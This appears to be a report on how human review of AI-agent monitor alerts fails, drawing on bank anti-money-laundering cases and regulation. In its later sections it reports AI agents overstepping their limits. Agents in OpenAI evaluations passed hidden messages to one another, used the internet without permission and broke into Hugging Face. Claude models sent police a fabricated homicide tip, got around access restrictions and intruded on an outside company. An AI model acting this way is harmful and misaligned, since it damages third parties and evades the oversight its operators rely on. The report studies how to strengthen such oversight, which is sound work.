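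In a separate test, the team's monitor detected 89% of 120 violations. If people saw only the monitor's alerts and both rates carried over, the whole system would catch about 68% of violations with the best display and 40% with the short description. Switching from the short description to the best display would therefore help far more than perfecting the monitor, which could raise the 40% only to 45%.

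In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The table shows the group that approved every action individually. Another group first wrote standing rules, and mostly chose to have the agent ask them each time. About 60% of the overreaching actions in this second group went ahead. A person had approved 133 of those 148 actions, so sending a case to a person did little to stop it.

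The last row is from *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026). Thirty-six people used a coding agent that sometimes introduced hidden defects, and they found and fixed 28 of 71. After 79% of the failures, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they succeeded and 5.8 minutes on the others, so time spent was a better sign of a careful review than confidence.

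A more convenient display can make overconfidence worse. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) built a display that helped 12 people find errors faster. Their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and they became more confident in the agent when they missed an error. A study this small could have missed a modest gain in accuracy. But a lab that judged its reviewers by speed or confidence would have considered the display a success. The researchers could see the problem only because they knew the correct answers.

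None of these people were professional reviewers, who should do better with training and more time. But in every study at least a third of the items had the problem, compared with 1% of the alerts in the invented month. If the low-prevalence effect applies to this work, the same people would miss a larger share of the problems in a real queue. The r of 80% used in the calculations so far is therefore optimistic for a lab that hasn't measured its own.

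### Fatigue, seeded errors and limits on load

Hospitals and security teams use the term "alarm fatigue" when staff respond less and less to alarms because most of them are false. Something similar happens with AI agents' requests for user approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request did not make clear what the action would do. (Some reports involved both.) The reports suggest that people who receive too many requests stop reading them, but they cannot show how often fatigue leads to harm, because they leave out cases where nothing went wrong.

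Reviewers' fatigue can also be mistaken for trust in the agents. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver. If a lab's reviewers close more alerts as harmless each month, that alone doesn't show that its agents have improved. If the reviewers' catch rate on planted cases has fallen over the same months, tiredness is a more likely explanation.

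In a study described by CASRA (2018), a Swiss aviation security research center, airport screeners under high workload began to miss more planted images after ten minutes, and their performance then declined faster. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, link misses of rare targets to lapses of attention in a study of 60 people. The EU lets screeners inspect images for only 20 minutes at a time, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that there is little evidence for that particular limit.

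*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government in August 2026, recommends a maximum load for each reviewer. It also recommends tracking the age of the queue, approvals per hour, time spent on each case, how often reviewers escalate or override, and how many seeded errors (planted cases) they detect. Together, these measures could show where to set the maximum load. If reviewers catch 80% of seeded errors at 20 cases a day but only 40% at 40, the extra 20 reviews don't increase the number of harmful cases they find.

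The report suggests three sources of test material: synthetic failures, outputs already known to be bad, and replays of near misses. The right answer to a constructed case is known from the start. Historical cases are first judged by people with plenty of time and information, and the operator then compares their verdicts with what reviewers decide at normal workload. The difference shows how much accuracy reviewers lose to time pressure and fatigue. The report also proposes asking reviewers to reconstruct what happened in a completed workflow and why, and recording their mistakes. This would reveal reviewers who reject the right cases for the wrong reasons. The report does not test whether these recommendations work.

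### Whether planted cases resemble real misconduct

The main objection to planted cases is that they may differ from real misconduct, and if they do, a good score means little. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) supports this concern. In the study, 51 airport screeners rated the realism of 600 planted images. About 34% of the images had visible flaws or showed an implausible situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners at the airport studied caught 88% of planted images, but some may have noticed the flaws rather than the weapons.

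Tests with real objects have sometimes gone much worse. Good Morning America cites an ABC News report that undercover inspectors got weapons or explosive materials past the TSA 95% of the time. The two figures are not directly comparable, since they come from different countries and the inspectors were testing the whole checkpoint. Still, the gap is large enough that a high score on planted images is, on its own, poor evidence that real objects will be caught.

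Some of the flaws come from how the images are made. Adding a stored image of a gun to the X-ray of a passenger's bag can leave the gun floating at an odd angle or passing through a shoe. Some systems for checked baggage instead show an X-ray of a complete bag that contained the item, and staff can discard unconvincing images beforehand. A lab can likewise splice a harmful action into an ordinary trajectory, which may leave a jarring transition, or stage an entire run in a test environment, which takes more work but produces a more coherent trajectory.

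Operators can also check whether planted cases look real. In *SusBench* (2025), researchers added manipulative pop-ups and offers to shopping websites. When asked about them later, 25 of 29 participants believed the websites themselves were responsible. A lab could mix planted and real alerts and ask reviewers to guess which are which. If reviewers do no better than chance, the planted cases look real, though they may still represent the wrong kinds of harm.

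Replaying real incidents avoids much of this problem. Anthropic, for example, could replay the two incidents in which Mythos Preview deleted jobs on a computing cluster and see whether a revised second stage passes them on to researchers. But replays include only incidents that somebody discovered, which are probably easier to detect than the rest. And once a lab has adjusted its monitor to catch a particular incident, replaying that incident shows only that the adjustment worked.

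Having several people write cases independently gives a wider range of cases, and comparing the monitor's results for each author shows how much the flag rate depends on who wrote them. Suppose five authors each write ten of the 50 planted cases, and the monitor flags 10, 10, 9, 8 and 3 of them. The total is still 40, but the interval of 66% to 90% no longer describes the uncertainty, because it is calculated as if the 50 cases were independent draws. An interval based on the differences between the five authors runs from about 44% to 100%. The fifth author's cases are the most useful because they point to a kind of harm that the monitor handles badly.

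Even with these precautions, the operator should usually treat the result as an upper bound. Authors tend to write cases that they know how to recognize, and real misconduct includes kinds that nobody has thought of. Planted cases also make harm more common in the queue, which may make reviewers more attentive while planting continues. In the invented month, adding 40 planted cases raises the harmful share of what reviewers open from 1% to about 8%. The result is no longer an upper bound if authors deliberately write cases that are harder to recognize than anything real agents do, so the operator should report such cases separately.

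An upper bound on the share of harm caught still gives a rough minimum for the total. In the invented month, reviewers confirm four real harmful trajectories. If the system catches at most 64% of harm, the rate measured on the planted cases, there were probably at least six. This is below the true total of ten because the monitor detects only 50% of real harm, compared with 80% of the planted cases.

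## Alert caps, backlogs and alerts nobody acted on

The planted cases in the last section gave an overall detection rate of 64%, on the assumption that somebody opens every alert promptly and acts on what they find. Let o be the share of alerts on harmful cases that somebody opens in time to matter, and a the share of recognized cases in which the organization then takes the necessary action. The full calculation is:

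share of harm acted on = d × o × r × a

If d and r are both 80%, as before, and o and a are both 75%, the result falls from 64% to 36%.

An alert cap is a fixed limit on the number of alerts, whatever the scores. It lowers d, because harmful cases beyond the cap never become alerts. A backlog lowers o, because alerts wait while the harm continues. The last factor, a, falls when staff read an alert, understand it and let the activity go on. A cap may leave no record of what it suppressed, whereas anyone can count the alerts in a backlog, and a person who dismisses an alert usually records the decision.

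### How U.S. Bank capped its alerts

U.S. Bank, then the fifth largest bank in the United States, capped the number of its alerts for at least five years. The details come from the *Complaint* (2018) by the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York and FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), both from February. The complaint's claims are allegations, but the bank's parent company admitted in a related agreement that the bank had willfully failed to maintain an effective anti-money-laundering program and to report suspicious transactions.

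Each month, the bank's monitoring software scored how unusual each transaction was for the customer, added up the scores for each account or customer, and raised alerts on the highest totals. It also raised alerts using 22 rules that searched for particular signs of suspicious activity.

The bank followed the vendor's recommendation and set the scoring tool to produce a fixed number of alerts a month, whatever the level of risk. This was in effect the top-500 rule discussed earlier. The bank cut the number from 1,500 in 2004 to 500 by 2009, even as it grew. If its accounts had doubled in those years, the share that raised an alert in the scoring tool would have dropped by five-sixths, although nobody had found that the other accounts were safe. The bank also capped alerts from the six rules that usually produced the most.

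A "90-day rule" suppressed still more alerts. If an account had raised an alert in the previous 90 days, the 22 rules could not flag it again, even if the earlier alert had led to a suspicious activity report (SAR). U.S. Bank's software dropped the repeated alerts, though a bank can sensibly add them to a case that is already open. A later review of only three of the rules found that in 2013 the 90-day rule had suppressed about 6,900 "productive" alerts by FinCEN's count, or as many as 6,000 by the complaint's. For comparison, the scoring tool, at 500 alerts a month, would have raised only 6,000 alerts of any kind in a year.

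The caps let the bank employ fewer people. It had 25 to 30 investigators for much of the period, and still only about 30 in 2012, when it had more than $340 billion in assets. The team grew mainly when the bank acquired other banks, and experienced investigators left because the bank paid less than competitors. By 2007 an employee had noted that the number of rule alerts the team worked depended increasingly on staffing alone, and had called this a risk.

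### Test results that changed nothing

Starting in 2007, the bank tested its caps on the rules by having investigators review samples of the cases just below the caps. In November 2011, staff concluded that 30% to 80% of the cases sampled over the previous year had led to a SAR. FinCEN gives the average as 50%.

By the cost rule, this was far from a sensible stopping point. If a review costs a bank $500 and half of the next cases would lead to a SAR, each additional SAR costs $1,000, so a bank that stops there is acting as if a SAR were worth less than $1,000. In the invented month, the last case that staff reach has only a 0.5% chance of being harmful. A SAR records a suspicion, not a proven crime, so the two percentages measure different things, but a hundredfold difference is too large for that to explain.

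Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but the bank stopped the tests in April 2012 instead. FinCEN concluded that it did so because the tests kept revealing a problem that the bank was not fixing. The bank's anti-money-laundering officer had warned in a December 2009 memo that a regulator could "very easily argue" that the results called for more reviews.

The warnings also failed to reach people who could have acted on them. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had told U.S. Bank several times not to fit its monitoring to the size of its staff. But compliance employees generally disclosed weaknesses to the regulator only in response to specific requests. In 2013 employees drafted a presentation for the chief executive warning that the caps could lead to missed SARs and fines. The chief compliance officer removed the references to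 caps before the presentation went ahead.

A lab could make such results harder to ignore by committing in writing, before the tests, to how it will respond. For example, it might commit to lowering its threshold or hiring reviewers if more than 2% of the cases sampled just below the threshold prove harmful. Managers could still break the commitment or cancel the tests, but they would have to do it openly.

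U.S. Bank also neglected alerts that its systems and staff did raise. A review of wire transfers in June 2013 found that more than 57,000 customers had triggered alerts (some may have been duplicates) and that the bank had examined fewer than 100 of them. For years, employees also filled in referral forms about suspicious Western Union transfers by non-customers, which the software did not monitor. The anti-money-laundering department investigated none of those forms until June 2013.

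### What the look-back found

In June 2014, questions from the OCC led the bank's chief risk officer to hire outside lawyers, and the bank began to correct its monitoring. Under a 2015 order from the OCC, it then carried out a look-back, a later re-examination of activity that it should have reviewed at the time. The look-back produced 24,179 new alerts and 2,121 late SARs, on transactions worth about $719 million. FinCEN breaks down the late reports as follows:

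| Subject of the look-back | Late SARs | Value of the transactions |
|---|---|---|
| Alert caps, in several six-month periods from July 2012 to June 2014 | 987 | over $220 million |
| Rules, September 2015 to February 2016 | 541 | over $90 million |
| Unmonitored money transfers, January to June 2014 | 431 | over $12 million |
| High-risk customers and cash vault services, May 2014 to April 2015 | 162 | over $380 million |

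FinCEN attributes the 1,528 SARs in the top two rows, 72% of the total, to suppressed alerts. But the 162 SARs in the bottom row account for more than half of the money, so ranking the gaps only by the number of missed reports would put the largest gap by dollar value last.

About 9% of the look-back's alerts led to a SAR, compared with 30% to 80% of the cases in the earlier tests. One likely reason is that the tests sampled cases just under the caps, while the look-back included alerts far below them and activity the bank had never monitored. A high yield just below a cap is a good reason to raise the cap, but it doesn't show that alerts much further down are equally suspicious.

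A consultant the bank hired in 2014 had already found the same pattern on a small scale. The consultant could find no reasonable explanation for the activity in 26 of 68 accounts (38%) that the rules had flagged but the caps had excluded, and in 21 of 97 (22%) for the scoring tool. The samples are small, so the margins are wide, roughly 27% to 51% for the rules and 14% to 31% for the scoring tool, but even the low end of either range would have justified more reviews. The consultant also estimated that raising the scoring cap from 500 to 1,000 alerts a month would have produced 561 more SARs between April 2006 and December 2008. That is 17 a month from at most 500 extra alerts, a yield of at least 3.4%.

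In February 2018, FinCEN imposed a $185 million penalty, the OCC imposed a $75 million penalty, and the parent company agreed to forfeit $528 million. These sums overlap because FinCEN treated most of its penalty as paid once the parent company had paid the forfeiture. Bethencourt, in *FinCEN Fines Former Compliance Executive for AML Failures*, puts the total at more than $613 million. Two years later, FinCEN fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000 for failing to prevent violations during his tenure.

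At $500 each, reading all 24,179 look-back alerts would have cost about $12 million. Most of the look-backs covered about six months, so five years of such reviews might have cost about $120 million, a fifth of what the authorities collected. This comparison is rough and relies on hindsight. A manager in 2009 could not have known that the authorities would find the caps or how much they would charge, which may be why the saving looked attractive.

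### Alerts lost to gaps and faults

A monitor can fail to create alerts even when nobody has capped their number. TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024 to criminal charges over its monitoring. According to the plea agreement, quoted in Bradley's *$3B TD Bank AML Settlement Is A Wake-Up Call For All Banks* (2024), the bank did not substantively update its transaction monitoring from at least 2014 to 2022 and left trillions of dollars of transactions unmonitored. Prosecutors dated the gap to at least 2008 and called it "well-known", according to Latham & Watkins' *Landmark Bank Secrecy Act Resolution Signals Increasing Focus on Banks' Anti-Money Laundering* (2024). Much of the unmonitored money moved through ACH, the US network for electronic payments such as salaries and bills.

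FinCEN found that TD Bank had willfully failed to file suspicious activity reports (SARs) on about $1.5 billion of suspicious transactions. The bank admitted only the facts in its plea agreement and neither admitted nor denied the rest, according to ABA Banking Journal (2024). It agreed to pay the Justice Department a $1.43 billion criminal penalty and $452.4 million in forfeiture, and to pay FinCEN $1.3 billion.

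TD Bank's gap was worse in one respect than U.S. Bank's caps, because it left whole categories of payment unmonitored. A capped system still flags the most suspicious accounts, but in an unmonitored category even the most blatant laundering raises no alert. Sampling just below the threshold doesn't reveal that laundering either, because the transactions have no scores.

Software faults can have the same effect. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase's US arm monitored transactions for its European business. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Settlement Notice Coinbase Europe Limited* records that data configuration errors kept 5 of the 21 scenarios for detecting high-risk activity from working fully. The other 16 kept producing alerts, so reviewers would not have seen an empty queue. Counting alerts separately for each rule makes a fault like this easier to spot.

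Anthropic had a related failure in its monitoring of people. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, about 50,000 contractors had access to Claude without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. The setting that disabled the blocking also disabled the logging, so flagged exchanges reached no reviewer. Staff could find them later only by searching the raw transcripts, which Anthropic did with another model's help.

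Planted cases can reveal this kind of failure if the operator sends them through every route that real work takes. If a planted case that should raise an alert never reaches the reviewers' queue, the operator learns of the fault the same day. An ordinary test of d, which runs the monitor directly on a file of planted cases, would not reveal a setting that disconnects the monitor from the queue.

### Why queues grow so fast

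Managers may prefer a cap because the alternative is a queue, and waiting times rise steeply once reviewers are almost fully occupied. Suppose that the team in the invented month works 20 days, can complete an average of 25 reviews a day, and takes alerts in order of arrival. Let ρ (rho) be the number of alerts divided by the number of reviews that the team can complete in the same time. The simplest textbook model treats the team as a single reviewer, with alerts arriving independently at random and review times that are mostly short but occasionally very long. The average wait before a review starts is then

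ρ / (25 × (1 − ρ)) working days

| Alerts per month | Share of capacity in use (ρ) | Average wait before review |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 50% | 19 minutes |
| 400 | 80% | 1.3 hours |
| 450 | 90% | 3 hours |
| 475 | 95% | 6 hours |
| 495 | 99% | 4 working days |
| 500 or more | 100% or more | no limit |

Going from 450 alerts to 495 adds 10% to the work but makes the average wait eleven times as long, because reviewers cannot use a quiet morning to read alerts that have not arrived yet. Once a busy day leaves them behind, they can catch up only with spare capacity, and at 495 alerts, which is 99% use, they have almost none.

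Real waits are likely to be longer than those in the table, because alerts often arrive in bursts. A faulty update can make hundreds of agents misbehave in the same afternoon. In a standard approximation, the average wait is proportional to the variability of arrivals and review times, measured as variance divided by the square of the mean. If both were ten times as variable, every wait in the table would be about ten times as long. The table also counts only working hours, so an alert raised on Friday evening waits until Monday whatever the value of ρ.

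When alerts arrive faster than staff can review them, the backlog keeps growing. With 550 alerts and 500 reviews a month, it grows by 50 a month. After a year it holds 600 alerts, and a new alert waits more than a month for review. If traffic doubles at the higher threshold, about 1,010 alerts arrive each month. After six months the backlog is about 3,060 alerts, and a new alert waits another six months. Doubling the staff at that point would not reduce the backlog, because they could review only 1,000 alerts a month while 1,010 new ones arrived. Tripling the staff would clear it in about six months.

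Even in a typical month, the higher threshold produces about 505 alerts for 500 reviews. The gap is negligible in a calculation that covers one month, but over many months the queue keeps growing, by at least five alerts a month on average. If the operator raised the threshold until only 450 alerts arrived, the average wait would settle at about three hours. This would drop the 55 weakest alerts. If each has about a 0.5% chance of being harmful, the operator would miss about 0.3 harmful trajectories a month but review all the remaining alerts promptly. That is probably worthwhile where agents can do more damage every hour, but it might not be for offline reviews of slow-moving problems.

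Reviewing the highest scores first protects the most suspicious cases from the delay. But once the team is over capacity, the lowest-scoring alerts may never be reviewed, which has the same effect as a cap. The operator can at least count them and review a random sample to estimate how much harm the queue contains.

### The backlogs at Block and Coinbase

Block, the company behind the payment service Cash App, let its alert queue run over capacity for years. NYDFS's *Consent Order* (2025), from New York State's financial regulator, describes a backlog that grew from about 18,000 alerts in 2018 to more than 169,000 by 2020. Block had not predicted how many alerts its new customers would generate or how many staff it would need, and its new monitoring tools produced more alerts. A better monitor can therefore slow the whole system if the operator doesn't add reviewers or raise the threshold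 at the same time.

Block's procedures gave analysts 60 days from an alert to recommend whether to file a suspicious activity report (SAR). The New York State Department of Financial Services found that, between February 2021 and September 2022, investigations began an average of 70 days after the alert, 10 days after the recommendation was due. Block filed the SAR an average of 129 days after the alert, and sometimes more than a year after it, and the suspicious activity could continue in the meantime. Block agreed to pay a $40 million penalty, which also covered other failings.

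One of those failings concerned Block's thresholds for Bitcoin transfers. One of its systems raised an alert only when more than 1% of the recipient's wallet was connected to wallets associated with terrorism, and blocked the transfer automatically only when the share exceeded 10%. NYDFS objected that any transfer to a terrorism-connected wallet is illegal and that Block had no risk analysis to support a threshold above zero. More alerts would have lengthened Block's queue, but a shortage of reviewers doesn't justify tolerating a prohibited act. An operator could instead block such transfers automatically, which requires no review unless a customer disputes the decision.

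Coinbase reached the same position faster. Its platform handled 25 times as much transaction activity in November 2021 as in January 2020, Payments Dive reports. By late 2021 more than 100,000 alerts were waiting, and Coinbase left some potentially concerning activity uninvestigated for months. In 2023 the company agreed to pay New York a $50 million penalty and spend another $50 million on compliance.

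Coinbase's attempt to clear the backlog caused a second problem. It hired more than 1,000 outside contractors, according to White & Case's *New York State Department of Financial Services and Coinbase reach $100 Million*. An audit firm later checked the work of a few contractors who had together closed more than 73,000 alerts, and more than half of those closures failed, according to Schulte Roth & Zabel's *NYDFS Announces $100 Million Settlement* (2023). A failed check does not prove that the alert was wrongly closed, since the analyst may have reached the right conclusion but documented it poorly. But Coinbase could no longer rely on more than 36,000 decisions that its records showed as complete.

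The size of the queue is therefore a poor measure of recovery. A lab that rushes through a backlog raises o, the share of alerts that somebody opens, but may lower r, the reviewer's catch rate. If hurried reviewers open every alert and recognize 40% of the harmful cases, they find no more than careful reviewers who open a random half of the alerts and recognize 80% of the harmful cases in that half. Rushing is also worse because the cases it misses leave the queue as reviewed, while unopened alerts stay there and can still be read later. The lab could check whether r had fallen by mixing planted cases into the backlog.

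### The alert that did not stop a run at OpenAI

An alert can also reach a person quickly and still change nothing. In July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The technical report that OpenAI published in August shows that staff had several earlier chances to intervene:

| Date | What people or monitors noticed | What OpenAI did |
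|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and using the internet without permission | The report describes no escalation |
| June 27 | A security tool flagged unusual scanning of the research network | Responders traced it to an evaluation, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| July 5 | Monitoring systems raised an alert after heavy agent activity had disabled an internal service | Responders found that the service was compromised, took it offline and revoked credentials; evaluations resumed on July 7 |
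| July 19 | A security tool flagged unusual activity linked to the same service | Staff investigated, stopped the evaluations and informed Hugging Face on July 20 |

The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13, two weeks after the June 27 alert. The monitor had worked, and responders had identified the source, including the agents' improvised message board. But on July 5 and 6, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or see why it mattered. Each response dealt with the immediate technical problem, and nobody with the authority to halt the evaluations connected those problems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* quotes OpenAI's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response."

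The context helps explain the June 27 decision. A cybersecurity evaluation asks agents to find and exploit weaknesses, so scanning a network may look like part of the exercise, and an alert is weaker evidence of trouble than the same alert from an agent formatting a spreadsheet. But the decision also depended on costs. By the earlier comparison between clearing and blocking a case, stopping is worthwhile when the chance of harm exceeds B/(B + L), where B is the cost of stopping harmless work and L is the loss from letting harmful work continue. If a pause costs $10,000 and an intrusion $10 million, the responders should pause the run whenever the chance of an intrusion is above about 0.1%. They could therefore have had good reason to stop the activity even if they thought it was probably harmless.

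OpenAI's new rules follow similar reasoning. The company aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging concerning activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and the people paged may end the experiment. If the teams cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, whereas previously a run continued unless staff had a reason to stop it.

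OpenAI expects people to decide whether to pause work over unresolved issues, although CyberScoop's article on the OpenAI report describes the pause as automatic. In August, the company was still building the software to terminate evaluations when nobody responds to a page, which matters at night, when the person on call may be asleep. OpenAI also plans to define which behaviors require escalation and who may pause or terminate the affected work, and to build tools that can halt all runs of a certain type at once.

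A promise to respond within 30 minutes requires staff who are often idle. In the queueing model above, the average wait stays under 30 minutes only if reviewers are busy at most about 61% of the time. To start 95% of reviews within 30 minutes, they can be busy only about 18% of the time. No lab is likely to staff its ordinary review queue that generously. Paging solves this by giving the few most severe alerts their own responders, but it stops working if too many alerts qualify. If severe alerts woke someone several times a night and were nearly always false, the fatigue described in the last section would probably return.

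OpenAI believes that its current monitoring would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but the company made the estimate after studying the incident and improving its detection of exactly this behavior. An earlier page would have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and staff had two weeks to act on the June 27 alert. The change in who has to justify a decision may therefore matter more than the faster alert. The quick response to the September 2026 breach is encouraging, but it is only one case.

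### Acts that came to light weeks or months later

Some harmful acts become known long after the agent has finished, and it may not be clear which part of the system failed. On July 18, 2026, an automated test had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up and perform tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and the model sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. Anthropic disclosed the act on October 9, almost 12 weeks later. The police, whose system had flagged the tip as spam, called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

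Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four groups of unintended actions, one of which includes the tip. The other three are exploiting a basic software flaw on a server, getting around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to evade the limits of a web tool. Anthropic judges that the cases had minimal real-world impact, but it turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior. This suggests that the monitoring had not reliably caught it before.

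The test instructions may partly explain the miss. They prohibited Claude from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but not from submitting forms. A monitor that checked only for broken instructions probably would not have flagged the tip. The tip offered information about somebody seen near the scene, which would also look ordinary to a reviewer who did not know the agent had made it up.

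In another case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into an outside company's system during a cybersecurity evaluation in January 2026, and Anthropic didn't discover this until August. SecurityWeek reports that an earlier review of roughly 141,000 transcripts that Anthropic believed involved internet access found three other incidents but missed this one because it left out a separate batch of affected transcripts. Anthropic came across that batch while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator, and found the fourth incident in it.

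The missing incident was not in the transcripts the scan covered, so the scan may have worked perfectly on those transcripts. Before starting a look-back, a lab should therefore list every system its agents ran on and compare the number of runs on each with the number of transcripts collected. U.S. Bank's look-back was also incomplete. It covered only selected periods of the years when the caps were in force, so the bank has no count of the reports it should have filed for the rest of those years.

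## What bank regulators expect of threshold tuning

U.S. Bank fitted its alerts to the size of its staff, which federal examiners tell banks not to do. Under the FFIEC examination manual, examiners check that a bank has enough reviewers and has not set its volume of alerts "solely to meet existing staffing levels." An operator who follows the capacity rule comes close to breaking that standard. Supervisors want banks to match thresholds to their risks, test them regularly, record how they chose each one, and have them validated by someone independent of the people who run the system. Some of these expectations are law and others are advice, and US agencies rewrote much of the advice in 2026.

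### What federal examiners check

Under the FFIEC manual, each bank's management chooses its own thresholds, and should document them and be able to explain why they suit the bank's risks. Before using a new filter, the bank should look for common laundering techniques that the filter would miss. The manual gives the example of a filter for structuring that reacts only to daily cash transactions above $10,000, which would miss structured deposits because they stay below that amount.

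The bank should periodically test the thresholds it uses. Only a few people should have access to the settings, and changes should generally need approval from the compliance officer or senior management. Someone independent should validate that the system detects potentially suspicious activity.

Examiners also test the monitoring system's detection rate themselves. They choose a sample of customers based on the bank's risks and past weaknesses, and read two to three months of each customer's account statements. If they find unusual activity, they check whether the system detected it and, if not, look for the cause. To test the reviewers, they recheck a sample of the bank's decisions on whether to file a suspicious activity report (SAR).

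The statement test depends on unusual activity being fairly common among the customers sampled. In the invented month, an examiner who read 100 random trajectories would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of seeing at least one of the ten harmful ones. Focusing the sample on risky tasks would improve the odds, but the result would apply only to those tasks. An examiner of a lab's monitor would learn much more from planted cases for the same effort.

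The SAR filing deadline has a weakness that a lab should avoid copying. A bank has 30 days to file, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect, but the clock starts only when a review concludes that the activity is suspicious. A bank could therefore meet every deadline while unopened alerts waited for months. The manual partly closes this gap by asking banks to finish reviews in a "reasonable period of time", but it doesn't set a number of days. A lab can close it fully by measuring its response time from the alert, as OpenAI does with its 30-minute target.

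### New York's Part 504

New York went further and put detailed requirements for monitoring systems into a binding regulation, Part 504. Federal law had never codified them in such detail, according to the law firm WilmerHale (2016). The rule covers banks chartered by New York, as well as foreign bank branches, check cashers and money transmitters licensed there. It does not cover national banks such as U.S. Bank.

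Under the rule as reproduced by Justia, each institution must base its monitoring on an assessment of its own risks and use thresholds designed to detect potential money laundering. It must test the whole system, from incoming data to resulting alerts, before and after putting it into use. It must document its thresholds and the assumptions behind them, and keep checking whether they are still relevant. It must also identify every source of relevant data, control and audit changes to the program, and fund the program well enough to comply.

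Part 504 is less explicit on two of the supervisors' expectations. It calls for model validation where relevant but does not explicitly require an independent validator. It also does not require a written reason for each threshold change, although a bank that must document the assumptions behind its current thresholds would almost certainly have to give a reason for changing one.

NYDFS's *Banking Division Transaction Monitoring and Filtering Program Requirements and Certifications* shows how the final rule of June 2016 differs from the draft. The draft would have prohibited an institution from changing its program on the grounds that it lacked "the resources to review the number of alerts." The final rule dropped that ban. Instead, an institution that finds that part of its system needs material improvement must document the problem and its plans to fix it, and keep that record available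 for inspection.

A bank that is short of reviewers can therefore probably raise a threshold temporarily, if it can still defend the new value as a way of detecting money laundering. The funding requirement makes a permanent shortage much harder to defend.

The rule also requires the board or a senior officer to confirm by April 15 each year that the program complies, and the institution must keep the supporting records for five years. The draft included a warning that an officer who filed a false certification might face criminal penalties. The final rule omitted it but preserved the state's powers under other laws.

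### The model-risk guidance before and after April 2026

Federal agencies also publish general advice on model risk, the danger that a bank makes bad decisions because a statistical model is wrong or because staff misuse it. The 2011 version recommended checking a model's design, monitoring its performance and comparing its output with what happened. It also recommended "effective challenge", or critical analysis by objective, informed people.

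The Federal Reserve's *Interagency Statement on Model Risk Management for Bank Systems* (2021) explained how that advice applied to anti-money-laundering systems. It noted that most such systems put coverage ahead of efficiency, so a bank might accept more alerts to catch more suspicious activity. In the invented month, that could mean choosing the lower threshold. The statement permitted this trade but gave no guidance on how many extra alerts one more detection is worth.

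On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the FDIC replaced the 2011 guidance and rescinded the 2021 statement. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) sets no enforceable standards, and banks will not face supervisory criticism for failing to follow it. The older texts had no legal force either, but according to the law firm Davis Polk, examiners had long treated the 2011 guidance as if it were law.

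The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) says that non-compliance with the guidance "alone" will not bring criticism. Under the guidance, however, supervisors may still act against violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor model risk management. An examiner who finds an untested threshold can therefore probably no longer criticize the bank just for the missing test, and will have to show that the threshold weakened the bank's legally required program.

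Much of the old advice still describes good practice. Under it, banks generally validate a model before first using it and keep monitoring it as products, customers and markets change. People who challenge a model need expertise, independence and enough standing in the organization to bring about changes. The employees who tested U.S. Bank's caps had evidence for a change but lacked the standing to bring it about.

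The agencies expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers statistical risk scores but not fixed rules that have no statistical theory behind them, such as a rule that flags repeated cash deposits just under $10,000. It also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving," so it would not cover a language model that reads transcripts, as the monitors at AI labs do, even if a bank used one.

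Banks must still choose suitable controls for the systems that the guidance excludes. In the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies said they planned to request information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. The April guidance therefore gives AI labs no ready standard for validating their monitors.

### FinCEN's proposal and what remains binding

A week earlier, the Treasury's financial crimes bureau had proposed changes to the binding rules on anti-money-laundering programs. As FinCEN (2026) recounts, Congress set out the programs' four basic elements in 1992 and made them mandatory in 2001. The elements are internal policies and controls, a compliance officer, staff training and an independent audit function. The Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020 called for programs to direct more attention and resources toward higher-risk customers and activities.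 The proposal would add that instruction to the rules.

This would make it easier for a bank to defend a higher threshold for low-risk customers if it used the time saved on riskier ones. The defense would depend on how accurate the bank's risk ratings were. If launderers had accounts rated low-risk, the higher threshold would hide them, so the bank would still need to sample below the threshold in that group.

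According to Greenberg Traurig's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026), examiners reviewing a bank's staffing under the proposal would ask whether the bank allocated resources based on a reasonable assessment of its risks. They would also ask whether the bank failed to address a shortage that it knew or should have known about, and that could stop its AML/CFT program from working in some material respect. A growing backlog would be strong evidence of such a shortage.

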